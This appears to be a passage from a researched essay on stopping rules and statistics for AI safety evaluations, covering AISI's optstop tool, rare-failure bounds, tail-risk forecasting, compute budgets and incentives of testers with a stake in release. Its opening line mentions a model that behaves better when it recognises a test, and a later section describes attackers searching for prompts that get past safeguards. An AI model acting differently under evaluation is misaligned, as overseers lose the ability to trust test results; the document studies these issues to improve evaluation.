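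No threshold protects against a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because the guarantee covers only models that fail at least 1% of runs during testing.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AI evaluators have so far worried more about waste than about error. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released optstop, a tool that works with Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. Evaluators usually put every question to a model the same number of times, even when the answer has long been clear. *Optimal stopping*, AISI's announcement of the tool, notes that some evaluations now consume hundreds of millions of tokens, fragments of text a model reads and writes.

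In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes how optstop computes a credible interval for the model's success rate as results come in. This is a range that contains the true rate with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. Optstop stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, five percentage points by default. It applies this rule both to repeated runs of a single question and to a whole group of questions.

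The fallback is a stabilisation rule. The tool fits a line through the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is nearly flat, on the grounds that further runs are no longer narrowing the interval. If neither rule stops the testing, it continues to the end of its planned budget.

Stopping when the estimate is precise enough is much safer than stopping when the score looks good, because a tester who watches the score can wait for a lucky streak. A rule based on the width of the interval treats a score of 20% the same as a score of 80%. Inspect allows either kind of rule. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, a page of the software's documentation, testers can use Inspect to skip runs based on the results so far, and a developer could write a rule that stops when the score looks good. Someone reading the results needs to know which rule the tester used. Optstop helps by recording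 each decision to stop and the reason for it.

But the precision rule isn't quite neutral. For yes-or-no scores, the interval shrinks fastest when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. The rule therefore stops a test of dangerous capabilities soonest when the success rate is near zero, which is the result the developer hopes for. Pilditch warns that a string of failures makes the estimate look precise when a rare success hasn't turned up yet.

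Optstop therefore has a safeguard for estimated success rates below 1%. It multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than one percentage point instead of five. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous measure) with low, middling and high performance. The pass-or-fail tests used public sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and the others used a writing benchmark on which Pilditch varied the length of the model's answers. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten runs per question. Pilditch let every test run to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so the shortened and full tests drew on the same data.

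Optstop would have cut the planned runs by between 57% and 97%. Scores changed by only 0.006 on average, and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Pilditch tested the nine settings separately for equivalence, three were inconclusive, but an analysis that pooled all nine found a negligible average difference. This is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks include many unnecessary runs. The reduction depends on the original plan, and Pilditch expects a smaller one when the plan has fewer runs to begin with.

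The nine settings provide much weaker evidence about danger. Their lowest success rate was about 5%, so the safeguard never switched on. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data, where the lowest success rate was nominally 1% but came out at 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%, much closer to 0.65%.

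However, that experiment switched the safeguard on at estimates below 10%, not at the default of 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%, so if the tool compares that same estimate with the threshold, the safeguard would have stayed off at the default setting and testing would still have stopped at 120 runs. A test at the default settings is needed to confirm this.

Rates well below 1% are even harder to estimate. For pass-or-fail scores, optstop's statistical model doesn't allow the success rate on any question to fall below 0.25%, so it could never return an estimate of 0.1%. Stopping early also skips runs in which a rare success might have appeared. If a model succeeds at something dangerous once in a thousand attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 86% in 2,000 runs, 60% in 910 and 11% in 120.

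Those figures assume that the success could come on any question, but it may come on only one. In the setting with the largest savings, optstop would have stopped after 54 runs, leaving at least 146 of the 200 questions unasked. Skipping those questions does no harm if the tester wants an average writing score, but it could be a serious mistake if the questions cover different routes to a weapon and the model can describe one of them.

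Finally, a narrow interval can still miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch states that optstop guarantees a certain interval width, not a certain error rate. A tester who wants to limit the chance of clearing an unsafe model should use optstop to measure performance and something like an e-value to decide whether to clear it.

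### Does the stopping rule matter once the results are in?

Many Bayesians think this concern about repeated checks of the data is misplaced. Anscombe pointed out in 1954 that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) observes that Armitage's designs for medical trials treated control of error rates as a primary requirement.

Gandenberger illustrates the disagreement with a story. Mammona works for a drug company and owns its stock. She treats patients until the data favour her drug strongly enough or her money runs out. Charis wants the drug approved only if it works, and fixes the number of patients in advance. By coincidence, they treat the same patients and get the same outcomes. Gandenberger asks whether Krino, the regulator, should treat their reports differently.

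It seems obvious that he should, since Mammona's procedure is more likely to make a useless drug look good. But it also seems obvious that he shouldn't, since the patients and outcomes are identical and the only difference is what Mammona would have done if the data had been different.

Bayes' rule supports the second answer. The probability of getting these data and stopping here is the probability of the data multiplied by the probability that the experimenter continued after each earlier result and stopped after the last. That second factor depends on the data but not on whether the drug works, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. In the running example, five good batches and two bad ones give odds of 8 to 1 whether the tester planned to test seven batches or to stop once good batches outnumbered bad ones by three.

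There is an exception if Krino suspects that Mammona ran a secret pilot study and chose her rule because the pilot went badly. Her choice of rule is then evidence about the drug, and he should lower his odds.

Even if Krino has no such suspicion, he still has a reason to care, because he can influence which rule experimenters choose next time. To see how much is at stake, suppose he has the payoffs from the running example and the companies pay for the tests. He announces that he will approve any product with odds of at least 8 to 1, the break-even point.

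Charis runs 14 batches and needs nine good ones. She wins approval for 69% of safe products and 1.7% of unsafe ones, which is worth 16.5 to Krino. Mammona stops the moment she has a lead of three. If she has plenty of money, she wins approval for practically every safe product and for one unsafe product in eight. Her rule is worth

½ × 60 × 1 − ½ × 480 × ⅛ = 0

Eight out of nine of the products that Mammona gets approved are safe, which matches Krino's posterior, so he has not been misled about any single product. But she never gives him more evidence than the minimum needed for approval, and at that minimum he gains nothing on average by approving. Charis often ends up with more evidence than she needed, and all of Krino's gain comes from that surplus.

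Gandenberger derives a general condition for when Krino should penalise the flexible rule. The rule's extra false approvals, multiplied by the odds that the product is bad and by the relative harm of a false approval, must exceed its extra correct approvals. In the example, the weighted false approvals come to 0.108 × 1 × 8 = 0.86, and the extra correct approvals to 0.31, so Krino does better to discourage the rule. It could do so by refusing to consider trials like Mammona's, which is roughly what conventional statisticians recommend.

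Here Krino has a better option than a ban. He could let Mammona test for as long as she likes but demand odds of 128 to 1. She would still get practically every safe product through, but only one unsafe product in 128. Her rule would then be worth 28.1 to him, more than Charis's fixed plan.

Krino must also stick to his threshold. Suppose he demands a lead of seven and Mammona runs out of money when the lead is five. Approving the product at that point has an expected value of 43.6, so a regulator who judges each case on its merits will approve it. If Mammona can foresee this, the higher threshold won't change how she tests. Gandenberger avoids the problem by assuming that Krino binds himself to his policy in advance, but this is a strong assumption for a regulator facing a popular product.

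Gandenberger imagines the only survivor of an apocalypse, who has the disease, finds a supply of the drug, and reads Mammona's report. He argues that she should ignore the stopping rule because nothing she does can influence future experimenters. He concedes that many people will feel otherwise, but replies that the best arguments for attending to stopping rules are about dishonest experimenters who might exploit us, and in her case there are no experimenters left.

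A business deciding whether to use one finished AI model is in much the same position as the survivor. It can take the evidence at face value if it has a sensible prior and the developer has reported every run. A regulator who will have to judge the same developer's next model is in Krino's position and should set the terms before testing starts.

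## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

The 299 clean runs that rule out a failure rate of 1% are still consistent with almost ten million failures in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To rule out rare failures, a tester needs to do many more runs or learn more from each one.

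### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. If the test runs are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate the tester can't rule out is the solution to

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is 0.0498. So pn is about 3, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

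To get the upper limit on the failure rate, 3/n, down to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs n = 30,000 runs without a failure. A model with exactly that failure rate would still fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
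| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Claiming a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, which is affordable for short questions but much less so for long tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 for one long run of a hacking task. At that price, 30,000 runs cost $300,000 and 3 million cost $30 million.

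In a Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing, a system that has completed n runs without a failure has only about a 50% chance of completing the next n without one. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only fairly modest reliability claims are scientifically justified. A stronger claim has to rest partly on evidence other than test runs, such as how the developer built the system or what would contain a failure.

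The 3/n limit also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often false in AI testing. Suppose a tester runs 300 prompts 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the prompt. The tester has 30,000 clean runs but only 300 independent results, so the limit is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The tests must also resemble real use. A developer can sample past conversations or run a small public trial, but people may use a more capable model for things nobody tried with the old one.

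Determined attackers break both assumptions, because they search for a request that works and then repeat it. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards every time. A tester who draws 30,000 prompts at random has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who tries 100,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it a thousand times or post it online. An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer tries. The 3/n limit therefore applies only to accidents in ordinary use, and the developer has to let skilled people attack the model to find out how well it resists attack.

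### Starting again after a failure

The calculation so far assumes that the system doesn't fail during testing. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses how much more testing a system needs after it fails and engineers repair it.

One example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, which takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. This modest target was enough because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system that used no software. The operator and the regulator also had a simulator that both accepted as representative of real emergencies. AI testers usually lack such a simulator.

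Requiring the repaired software to pass the same test again gives no credit for the clean results before the failure, but it also ignores the failure itself, and an early failure suggests that the software is bad. Littlewood and Wright compared two rules that take the failure into account. One keeps the original target of 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The other requires a 99% chance that the next 46 emergencies will all go well. Both require 4,602 clean results if nothing fails, but different numbers after a failure.

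| First failure occurs on test | Further clean tests needed, failure-rate target | Further clean tests needed, prediction target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The failure-rate target gives software that fails late an easier second test than its first, but the prediction target always makes the second test harder. One failure roughly doubles the expected failure rate for a given number of tests, so the total number of tests has to double as well. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction target because a regulator wants to know how the system will perform and because a failed test ought to count against the system.

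Neither version assumes any improvement from the repair, since nobody knows how much of the failure rate came from the fault the engineers removed. They also don't allow for a repair that introduces a worse fault, which Littlewood and Wright concede is a weakness. This is more serious for AI, because retraining a model to remove one behaviour can change others.

### Stopping when new kinds of failure become rare

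A tester who finds many failures also needs to know how many kinds are still undiscovered. I. J. Good published an answer in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came from his work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests.

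Suppose a tester runs 2,000 tests and sees 60 failures of 14 types, and six of those types occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. If real use resembles the tests, about 3,000 of the next million uses will produce a type of failure that the tester has never seen.

This works because the last test in a shuffled order reveals something new only if its type appears nowhere else in the sample. Six of the 2,000 tests meet that condition.

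A tester could stop when the estimate falls below a threshold such as 0.1%. But the estimate is noisy, since the count of six could easily have been four or nine by luck. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however the types are distributed. With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, it puts the true chance within about 11 percentage points of the estimate, which is useless when the estimate is 0.3%. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies the method to a procedure for sorting data into groups, warns that a rule based on this estimate alone may stop too early when the sample is small.

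Stopping as soon as the estimate looks low is also a form of optional stopping. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a different estimator that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. A developer who wants to justify a release with discovery rates should use a similar estimator.

Someone also has to decide which failures belong to the same type. If the tester in the example merges four of the six rare types into two pairs, the estimate falls from 0.3% to 0.1%, although the model hasn't changed. If no test fails, the estimate is zero, but that doesn't show that the model can't fail, so the tester should use the 3/n limit instead.

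Discovery rates also leave out what the undiscovered failures would cost. In 1988, the statisticians S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows proposed a stopping rule for software testing that includes this cost. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short explanation of their paper, uses a simple case in which a tester finds each remaining bug at a constant rate μ per day. If R bugs remain, another day of testing finds about μR of them. If fixing a bug before release instead of afterwards saves c, and each day of testing and delay costs f, testing is worth continuing while cμR is greater than f. The tester should therefore stop when about f/(cμ) bugs remain.

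In the worked example, finding a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, and μ is about 0.019. The rule ends testing on day 82, after 989 bugs have been found, with an estimated 261 still in the program. The data came from a simulation with 1,250 bugs, so the estimate was almost exactly right. If finding a bug saved the full cost of a day's testing, the tester would continue until about 52 remained.

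Leaving 261 bugs in a program is sensible if the developer can repair them later at modest cost. For a dangerous AI model, c has to include the harm each failure does before anyone repairs it. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), by the same two statisticians, counts lost business among the costs of testing and customer dissatisfaction among the costs of release. A developer who counted only those costs would leave out harm to everyone who isn't a customer and stop testing too soon.

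### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it the next time. Testers can estimate how often a prompt causes such a failure by sampling it repeatedly. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of prompts and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

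They found that as the number of prompts grows, the elicitation probability of the worst one tends to rise in a regular way. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the failure one time in a million (10^6), and the worst in 1,000 produces it one time in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 produces the failure about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A test that sampled each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have found no failures. The actual method transforms the ten highest probabilities so that this pattern becomes straight, then fits a line to them.

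The main experiment covered instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts are useful as a warning, but a tenfold error is large if a release depends on them.

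Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which takes little computation. The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling full answers and checking them for a keyword specific to the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time. None of the experiments included attackers who adapt to the model's replies, or changes in the kinds of prompts people send. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, and the increase from a laboratory test to public release can be much larger.

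A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), identifies two conditions for an accurate forecast. The line has to stay straight well beyond the tested range, and the small set has to include the kinds of task that turn out worst in use. A dangerous kind of task that is too rare to appear in the small set has no effect on the line, so the forecast may be much too low. On one set of natural prompts, the highest values in the larger set lay above the line, so the forecast underestimated the risk.

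*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts with 7,725 queries (309 questions in 25 wordings each). It uses 30% of them to forecast the rest. The forecasts cover only a little more than twice as many queries as they are based on, so even accurate forecasts would be little evidence that the method works for a thousandfold increase or more.

### Why stopping early favours release

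When testers search for hazards, the result is the worst thing they find. More searching may turn up something worse but can't make an earlier finding less serious. If each day of searching has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, a tester will miss it 60% of the time by stopping after 10 days and 13% of the time by stopping after 40. A tester who wants the model released therefore gains by stopping early.

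The incentive reverses when the tester is looking for a good score. A model with a 10% chance of passing a safety test on each attempt has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, so the tester gains by trying again, especially if nobody else learns of the failed attempts.

A developer wants a high score on programming tasks, because it attracts customers, and a low score on similar hacking tasks, because a high one may delay release. Both scores depend on how much computing the model can use on each task, so a developer can favour itself by allowing a lot for programming and little for hacking.

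In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how much these budgets matter. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. It could submit many answers per attempt, and it summarised its earlier work when its context window was full. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the usual range where budgets vary.

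| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

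A larger budget therefore doesn't always help. The two biggest gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

The evidence for hacking is stronger, and it matters more for safety. McFadyen and colleagues included earlier AISI data on ten models attempting 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* rates hacking tasks by the hours they would take a skilled human, and measures the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. On one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less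 than 30 million tokens. Repeating a test at a small budget wouldn't reveal these abilities, because every attempt would end too soon. A tool like optstop, which decides how many runs to make, therefore can't correct a per-run budget that is too small.

These results probably overstate what some users could achieve. In the hacking tests, the models got confirmation when they succeeded, and on the other benchmarks any correct answer counted, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A hacker can often see whether an attack has worked, so that feedback is fairly realistic, but someone trying to make a biological weapon can't check each step so easily. AISI also finds that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work.

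Too little effort can also leave whole levels of danger untested. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests that runs from mild dangers to severe ones. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects, which makes it a lower bound as long as the tests give no false alarms. The chance of missing a model that has crossed a danger threshold is

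P(miss) = e^(−D)

where D is the detection rate added up over every level between the threshold and the model's true level.

Suppose the threshold is level 5 and the model has reached level 10. If the detection rate is 0.5 at each level, D is 2.5 and the testers miss the crossing 8% of the time. If they lack the resources to test properly above level 6, and the detection rate there falls to 0.1, D is 0.9 and they miss the crossing 41% of the time. These figures correspond to one of Bova and colleagues' illustrations. They aren't estimates for any real set of tests, and Bova and colleagues say such estimates would be hard to make.

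Bova and colleagues also simulate what happens if competition leads developers to spend less on new tests. The estimates look accurate while the early tests still work, but those tests quickly fall behind as models reach levels that nobody has prepared for. The fall in spending is their assumption, although models of technology races predict something similar. Another danger they list is that developers dismiss early warnings as false alarms and use their remaining effort to justify the dismissal. More testing can then make a model look safer, even though the original finding was correct.

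Stopping tests early helps a developer only if it may release a model whenever testers have found no failures. If the developer has to show that the failure rate is below a set limit, stopping early makes that harder, because 300 runs without a failure support a limit of only 1 in 100. Decision-makers can impose such a requirement for accidents in ordinary use.

They can't do the same for dangerous capabilities, because a set of hacking tasks isn't a random sample of what attackers might attempt. They can instead require a graph of the model's results at increasing budgets. If the results are still rising at the largest budget, the tester has found only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define a minimum budget by checking whether the model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows. Stopping when results level off is much better than stopping at a fixed budget,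 but McFadyen and colleagues caution that results can also level off because of a time limit or a poor test set-up.

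## How a stake in release moves the stopping point

A tester who publishes every result honestly and immediately can still sway the decision by choosing when to stop testing. In *A Theory of Influence*, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) worked out how much influence that choice gives. In their model, one person can gather as much free evidence as he likes, and he wants the same decision whatever the truth is. A second person sees each result at the same time as the first, and makes the decision when the first stops. Their examples include a committee chair who decides when to end the discussion and call a vote, and a president who can pick the date of the next election.

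In this model, nobody hides anything and the chair knows only what the committee knows, so the committee can't treat his decision to end the discussion as a sign of bad news. He may be satisfied with what they have all heard, or afraid of what further discussion would reveal.

### What control over stopping is worth

Suppose the tester and the decision-maker in the running example are now different people. The decision-maker has the same payoffs as before, 60 for a safe release and −480 for an unsafe one, so release breaks even for her at a lead of three. Assume, as Brocas and Carrillo do, that she does what the tester wants when she is indifferent. The tester gains from release whether or not the model is safe, and for now tests are free.

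This tester stops at a lead of three because that is enough for release, and another batch could only put the release at risk. At any lower lead it keeps testing, because stopping would mean no release and further testing can't make that outcome worse.

Brocas and Carrillo give a simple formula for how often such a tester wins. If the probability of safety starts at p, and testing ends when it reaches either a higher value H or a lower value L, then

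P(reaching H first) = (p − L) / (H − L)

The formula holds because nobody can expect evidence to shift their belief in a particular direction, so the average of the possible final beliefs must equal the starting belief. In the example, p is 1/2, H is 8/9, and L is almost zero because a tester with free tests never gives up. The tester therefore gets release with probability (1/2)/(8/9) = 0.5625. The outcome is the same as for Mammona, the drug tester in Gandenberger's story. Every safe model is released, along with one in eight unsafe models, and the decision-maker does no better on average than if they had refused every model untested.

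If the decision-maker controlled the free tests herself, she would keep testing until she was practically certain, release the safe half of the models and gain 30 per model. When the tester controls them, the chance of release rises only from 50% to 56.25%. If a release is worth 60 to the tester, the tester gains an average of 3.75 per model and the decision-maker loses 30.

Better tests wouldn't help her. Brocas and Carrillo find that more accurate results make the belief reach one of its bounds sooner but don't change the chance that it reaches the upper bound first. (This ignores that leads come in whole batches.) A tester with no stake would use better tests to release fewer unsafe models, while a tester with a stake uses them to reach the same odds of 8 to 1 in less time.

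Henry and Ottaviani show that as the costs of testing and delay shrink to zero, a tester who can only choose when to stop does as well as one who could design any experiment and commit to publishing the outcome. A rule that standardises each test but lets the tester decide when to stop therefore does not reduce the tester's advantage from choosing when to stop.

The decision-maker may have a third option, such as releasing the model to a few vetted customers. Suppose she would allow limited release if the model is at least one-third likely to be safe, and full release at 8/9. If results go badly and the probability falls to 1/3, the tester can stop and keep the limited release, or keep testing and risk a refusal. The chance that the probability would then rise to 8/9 is (1/3)/(8/9) = 37.5%. So the tester stops if limited release is worth more than 37.5% as much to it as full release, and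 the decision-maker again gains nothing from the tests. If limited release is worth less than that, the tester keeps testing, and the decision-maker gains because the extra tests expose some unsafe models that she would otherwise have given to the vetted customers.

The decision-maker does much better if she can check the model herself, even if she never does. Suppose an audit that reveals whether a model is safe would cost her 10. At a lead of three, one model in nine is unsafe and the expected loss from unsafe releases is 53, so she would buy the audit. The tester doesn't want her to, because the audit would catch every unsafe model. It therefore keeps testing until it reaches a lead of six, where the expected loss is 7.4 and the audit is no longer worth buying. The decision-maker now gains 26.25 per model on average and never pays for an audit. Brocas and Carrillo prove that this holds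 generally when checking is cheap enough, and that the tester supplies more evidence the cheaper the check is. An agency that can rerun a developer's tests cheaply should therefore get better evidence even when it doesn't rerun them.

### When the tester pays for the tests

If each batch costs the tester 1 and a release is worth 60 to it, the tester still stops at a lead of three, but it no longer tests a disappointing model forever. It gives up at a deficit of four because that rule earns it 23.2 on average, compared with 23.0 for giving up at three and 22.6 at five. The table compares this tester with the tester with no stake and with one that gains only 20 from release.

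| Tester | Release at a lead of | Give up at a deficit of | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Unsafe share of released models | Average batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 7 | 3 | 87.6% | 0.68% | 0.78% | 13.0 |
| Gains 60 from release | 3 | 4 | 94.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 8.7 |
| Gains 20 from release | 3 | 2 | 77.4% | 9.7% | 11.1% | 5.1 |

The tester who gains 60 from release stops too early after good results and too late after bad ones. About 11% of the models released after this tester's evaluations are unsafe, compared with 0.8% for the tester with no stake.

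The size of the stake affects how long the tester keeps testing after bad results, but not the release point, which depends only on what the decision-maker will accept. With a gain below about 9, the tester wouldn't run any tests. With a gain of 20, it gives up at a deficit of two, sooner than a tester with no stake. With a gain between about 30 and 53, it would give up at the right point, but 11% of its releases would still be unsafe.

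Continuing to test a disappointing model is therefore weak evidence of bias. A reviewer can learn more from how much evidence the tester had when it stopped after favorable results. A tester that regularly stops with just over the minimum evidence is behaving as one with a stake in release would.

Under the example's original payoffs, which subtract 1 for each batch of tests and exclude the tester's private gain, the rule used by a tester with no stake is worth 11.6 per model. The rule used by a tester who gains 60 from a release is worth −8.7, because its releases bring the decision-maker nothing on average and it uses an average of 8.7 batches.

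### Three ways to divide control

Henry and Ottaviani examine how much power the decision-maker should have, and conclude that giving her more is not always the best remedy for the damage an interested tester causes.

Henry and Ottaviani's model has the same elements as the example. The company pays for the research and gains a fixed amount if the product is approved. The approver pays nothing for the research, gains from approving a good product, and loses from approving a bad one. Both get zero if the product is refused, and both lose from delay. The company can give up at any time. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, each based on a period in American drug regulation.

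In the first arrangement, the tester has authority. The tester may ask for approval only once, and if the decision-maker refuses, she gets no further evidence. The decision-maker therefore approves whenever the evidence reaches her break-even point. Similarly, in the early twentieth century, companies chose when to sell a drug and doctors decided whether to use it.

Under the second arrangement, which Henry and Ottaviani call no commitment, the decision-maker can answer any request by asking for more evidence but can't promise how much will satisfy her. They compare this with the system that followed a 1938 law.

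In the third arrangement, a committed decision-maker announces a standard before testing starts and keeps to it. The American regulator gained powers of this kind in 1962.

To apply these arrangements to the example, we assume, as in the earlier calculation, that each batch of tests shrinks later payoffs by 2%. Without some penalty for delay, a decision-maker who doesn't pay for tests would always ask for another batch, and a tester who foresaw this would never start. The tester gains 60 from release and pays 1 per batch.

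| Arrangement | Release at a lead of | Give up at a deficit of | Unsafe share of released models | Safe models withheld | Value to decision-maker | Value to tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's authority | 3 | 3 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0 | 19.8 |
| No commitment | 7 | 2 | 0.8% | 24.9% | 15.2 | 7.8 |
| Committed decision-maker | 6 | 3 | 1.5% | 12.3% | 17.1 | 9.9 |

Without commitment, the decision-maker requires a lead of seven, and a quarter of the safe models never reach it because a stricter standard makes the tester give up sooner. A tester that is two batches behind needs a net gain of five to reach a lead of three, but nine to reach a lead of seven. Gaining nine costs more, takes longer and is less likely to succeed, so the tester has less reason to continue.

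A decision-maker who can commit to a threshold in advance can account for this by promising to accept a lead of six. The tester will then tolerate one more bad result before stopping, which halves the share of safe models she loses. In return, she accepts slightly weaker evidence. Both sides do better than they would without commitment, and Henry and Ottaviani prove that this holds in general.

But she has to keep her word. When the lead reaches six, she would prefer to ask for another batch, since she doesn't pay for it. Krino, the regulator in Gandenberger's story, was tempted to do the opposite and accept less than he had announced. If one side can move the standard in either direction, the tester has little reason to plan around it.

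### Whether the developer's gain should count

Henry and Ottaviani find that society can do best by giving authority to the tester. Under every arrangement, the tester abandons some good products too soon because it pays for all the research but receives only part of the benefit. Authority reduces this loss because the tester needs less evidence to release a product. When research is expensive or delay is very harmful, society also benefits from approving products on weaker evidence than the decision-maker would demand.

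When research and delay cost nothing, the ranking reverses. A committed decision-maker can then insist on near-certainty and avoid both kinds of error, while a tester with authority still stops at her break-even point.

In the example, where release is worth 60 to the tester, the tester's authority gives the two sides a combined value of 19.8, the lowest of the three arrangements, compared with 22.9 without commitment and 26.9 with it. If release is worth 300 to the tester instead, the combined value is higher under authority (131.5) than under commitment (104.7). But the decision-maker receives nothing under authority and 18.6 under commitment, so society does better under authority only in the sense that the tester gains more than the decision-maker loses.

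This ranking depends on whether the benchmark includes the company's gain. Henry and Ottaviani's planner adds that gain to the approver's payoff, while the example's no-stake tester leaves it out. With the 2% cost of delay, that tester would release at a lead of six and give up at a deficit of two. If the developer's 60 counts as a further benefit to society, the best rule is to release at a lead of five and give up at a deficit of four.

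The interested tester with authority uses a threshold of three for releasing the model and three for giving up on it. It gives up too late if its own gain is excluded and too early if that gain is counted, but it releases too early in both cases. Counting the developer's gain justifies some persistence with a disappointing model, but it doesn't justify ending tests and releasing the model at break-even.

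There is good reason to leave most of that gain out, because a developer's revenue is money that customers pay. When Henry and Ottaviani add a price to their model, they treat it as a transfer, which doesn't change what is best for society. The product's value to its users is a real gain, but the example's 60 already includes it.

A regulator who counts the developer's gain also weakens her own position. With payoffs of 120 and −420, her break-even odds fall from 8:1 to 3.5:1. A tester with authority could then stop at a lead of two, where one released model in five is unsafe. Henry and Ottaviani show that a planner who weighs the company's interests can sometimes do better by handing the decision to someone who weighs only the patients' interests, because the tester knows that person is harder to satisfy and provides better evidence.

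### How well these models fit AI

Both models assume that everyone sees the results, whereas AI developers run most of their tests in private. This matters less if the tester can prove what it found and the decision-maker knows how much testing took place. The decision-maker can then assume the worst about anything the tester leaves out, and Brocas and Carrillo show that the tester gains nothing by withholding it. If she doesn't know how many tests the developer ran, she can't tell whether results are missing, so the developer could also mislead her by hiding them.

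Most developers also stand to lose from a disaster, so it is too harsh to assume that their gain from release has nothing to do with safety. Henry and Ottaviani leave these losses out of their main model and note that drug companies are largely shielded from liability unless they misrepresented the evidence.

Suppose the tester gains 60 from a safe release but loses money on an unsafe one. In the example without a cost of delay, the tester would run more batches than the decision-maker required only if the loss exceeded about 67, roughly a seventh of the total harm of 480. A smaller loss makes the tester quicker to abandon a model with bad results, but it leaves the release point at three.

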